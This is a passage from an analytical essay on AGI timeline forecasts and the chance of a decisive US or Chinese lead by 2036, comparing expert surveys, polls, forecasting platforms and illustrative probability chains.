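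The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 therefore depends on whether a forecaster uses the survey answers about every task or those about every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for every task was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If the 2024 curve has the same shape but is five years earlier, the chance by the end of 2036 is roughly 35% to 40%. For every occupation, the 2023 forecast was only 10% by 2037, and the 2024 figure is probably not much higher.

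AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and reporting a range instead of a median. For an earlier survey, this gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. By that estimate, the chance by 2036 is well below 20%. But averaging contradictory answers is a questionable way to find out what researchers believe.

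The wording of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance will reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second wording tends to produce later dates, although the two should agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns of such effects and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI. However, AI Impacts probably underrepresents employees of frontier companies, who tend to expect faster progress, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it took its names. This would bias its results toward later dates.

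### Shorter timelines

Respondents to a smaller, more recent poll expected AGI much sooner. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research when AGI would arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Two-thirds of the respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive by 2031. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. A system can meet that definition without beating top professionals in every occupation.

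That two-thirds is a share of people, so it can't be used as a probability. If everyone in a group gives AGI by 2031 a 55% chance, then 100% of the group "expect" it, but the group's probability is still 55%. In the same poll, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold the odd combination of views that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it either exists already or will arrive within five years. Anyone who expects a breakthrough that soon should be less sure which country will lead afterwards, since today's advantage in chips may count for less under a new method.

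Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can depend heavily on how it is defined. The forecasting website Metaculus has one question on "weakly general" AI, which mostly requires a system to hold a conversation, pass exams and play an old video game. Another question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Users have consistently expected AI to meet the first definition years before the second, though their median dates for both are before 2036.

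The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's first model extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports better modelling, somewhat more confidence and slightly shorter timelines. The group's central dates fall well before 2036, so it gives this milestone much more than a 50% chance by then. However, an Automated Coder might be useless at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. The group expects AGI to follow soon because such a system would speed up AI research, and that step depends on the bottlenecks that researchers try to describe with formal models of AI progress.

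The table gives rough estimates of the chance of each event by the end of 2036.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | About 15% |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply | 35–40% |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | About 10% |
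| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | No probability, but at least 66% of respondents expect it |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | AI replaces human coders at the leading company | Well over 50% |

A country could gain a great deal from AI that meets the last two definitions but not the first. Predictions of a decisive lead depend on AI that speeds up research or breaks into computers, and rarely require it to outperform the best tax accountant. The chance of AI with those research or hacking abilities by 2036 is higher than the panel's 15%.

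### How recent forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but some of the same forecasters have also predicted results for the next year or two. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the results came out. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

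This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each and three in total, so GPT-5.2 added just two problems to what AI could already do, according to a note to the same article. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

But other results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. The institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR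 published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Almost all the progress that the median expert expected in 2026 had happened by May.

The same experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. That implies a doubling time of more than three years from the Mythos Preview result, even though the record had just doubled within the survey period. Superforecasters expected it in 2028, which looks more reasonable.

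*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which 38 questions about AI and other global risks had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters predicted about equally well overall. Several underestimates of AI progress are weaker evidence than they appear, because one unexpected improvement in training methods can raise the scores on many tests at once.

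Forecasters with short timelines have made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an American company automating AI research during 2027 and building superintelligence by the end of that year. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. If everything in the scenario took 50% longer, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. That delay would be a serious error for anyone planning for 2027, but superintelligence would still arrive well within a forecast to 2036.

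These scores suggest that AI progress has been faster than the typical panelist expected and slower than *AI 2027* predicted. They are a reason to make the panel's AGI dates earlier, but it's unclear by how much. Moving all of them five years earlier would raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from about 15% to about 24%. A larger correction would be hard to justify from benchmarks alone, because programming tests have automatic marking and clear instructions, which most jobs lack.

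### Forecasts of who will lead

A Council on Foreign Relations survey came close to asking who will lead when it asked how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from April to June 2026, mostly from people in foreign policy and related fields. Respondents used a slider that ran from two or three actors to dozens of states and other organisations. Of the respondents, 46% chose the concentrated side and 54% the dispersed side, with few in the middle.

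If dozens of independent actors could build frontier models in 2035, neither the United States nor China could be far behind for long, since each would almost certainly be among them or could buy from them. If only "two to three actors" could build them, one country could have a decisive lead, but the two countries could also be equal, with one American company and one Chinese company. The survey therefore gives some support to doubts about a decisive lead and almost none to predictions of one.

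The split may come from a disagreement about technology. Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that one group expects better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects new methods or chips to make frontier models cheap. Answers also differed greatly by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. The majority for dispersion comes entirely from the oldest group. Most respondents lived in North America, and only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI.

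Asked what would change their minds, more than 65% of respondents said that the release of a major open-source frontier model would spread the ability to build frontier AI, while 53% said that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it. The second answer could support a prediction of a large lead, but only if just one country's AI industry survived the conflict intact.

In its 2025 assessment, Recorded Future predicted, without giving a probability, that the contest would become tighter, with China a close second and its models possibly outperforming American ones at times or in some sectors. This is a forecast that China will not be far behind, although people usually cite it as a forecast of an American lead.

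Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. If the chance is exactly 20% for the first five years and the same for the next five, the chance over ten years is 36%. But "surpass" could mean a lead of a week, so the chance that China gets 24 months ahead must be much lower.

Prediction markets have a similar limitation. Polymarket, for example, has let people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month, using LMArena's ranking to decide who wins. A high price for an American company shows only that traders expect it to be ahead on users' votes for a few weeks. State of AI likewise says that the Chinese win it predicts on a major leaderboard "would not settle the AI race".

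A forecasting platform could usefully ask how likely it is that the best Chinese model at the end of 2032 will score lower on a fixed index than the best American model from two years earlier. It could also ask the same question with the countries reversed.

### The chain of conditions

The usual argument for a decisive lead is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, the rival will be far behind then, and the lead will be decisive. A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of these three steps to get the chance that all of them happen, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

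| | Low set | High set |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The rival is then far behind | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The lead is decisive | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.6% | About 17% |

These sets are illustrations, not estimates. The first factor ranges from slightly above the expert panel's figure to a value nearer the AI Futures Project's view. The second ranges from the expectation that today's six-month lag will persist to the expectation that strict controls on chips and distillation will work. The third reflects disagreement over whether nuclear deterrence would survive a large lead in AI.

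The high result is 28 times the low one, and different views on AGI timing explain only part of that gap. If both forecasters were certain that AGI would arrive by 2036, their results would be 3% and 24%, still eight times apart. Someone can therefore expect AGI soon and still think a decisive lead is unlikely.

The 17% also covers a decisive lead by either country. If the forecaster with the high set thinks there is a 90% chance that the country far behind would be China, the chance of a decisive American lead is about 15%, and the chance of a decisive Chinese lead is just under 2%.

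Both results are slightly too high for a prediction about 2036, because a country that reached AGI late that year would have no time to use it. If a country needs two years to turn AGI into decisive power, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2034. The panel's answers imply about a 12% chance of that.

### Why the factors are linked

Forecasters often estimate the probability of each of the three steps separately and then multiply them. The result can be far too low, because the same facts can make all three steps more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI soon becomes very good at AI research.

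| | AI speeds up research (30%) | It doesn't (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| The rival is then far behind | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| The lead is decisive | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| All three | 31.5% | 0.6% | |

The correct overall probability is 0.3 × 31.5% + 0.7 × 0.6%, or 9.9%. Multiplying the three averages in the last column gives only 3.7%. Nearly all of the 9.9% comes from the first column, so studying whether AI is speeding up AI research would be a good way to improve this forecast.

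Secrecy could also link the steps, because companies that keep their best research systems to themselves make distillation harder. The importance of AI also depends on whether AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or something more important, and another 35% that it would rank with electricity, which did not make its inventors' countries dominant. A forecaster who assumes AGI by 2036 should put the first probability well above 35%, which raises the third factor.

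However, if AGI arrived very soon, neither country would have time to fall far behind. China's lag was about six months in late 2026, and even if Chinese progress stopped, the lag would not reach 24 months until mid-2028. A lag of that size would then have to last until mid-2029 to meet the one-year condition. China would need longer to get that far ahead because it would first have to catch up. Even with the extremely fast progress in *AI 2027*, the Chinese laboratory remains only months behind.

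A rival that expects to lose may also resort to theft, sabotage or threats of war before the leader can use its AGI. The second step would then make the third less likely, because the leader would face more determined resistance.

### Decisive leads outside the chain

A country could gain a decisive lead without all three steps. If Aschenbrenner is right, a lead of months could be enough. The leader might not need AGI either. An AI system that could track every nuclear submarine at sea would threaten one of the main guarantees of retaliation, even if it could do nothing else. A system that could break into a rival's military networks and stay there might have a similar effect. Both seem unlikely, partly because the rival would have other missiles and could change its networks, but forecasts should still account for them.

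The next table adds these routes, again with invented figures.

| Route | Low set | High set |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, and the rival is far behind | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6% | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 16.8% |
| AGI, and the rival is close behind | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.4% | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 4.2% |
| No AGI, but a narrow system is decisive | 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.4% | 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% |
| Total | 1.4% | 22.5% |

The extra routes more than double the low total but raise the high total by only a third. Someone who thinks a decisive lead is very unlikely should therefore focus less on when AGI will arrive and more on whether a short lead or a single military application could be enough.
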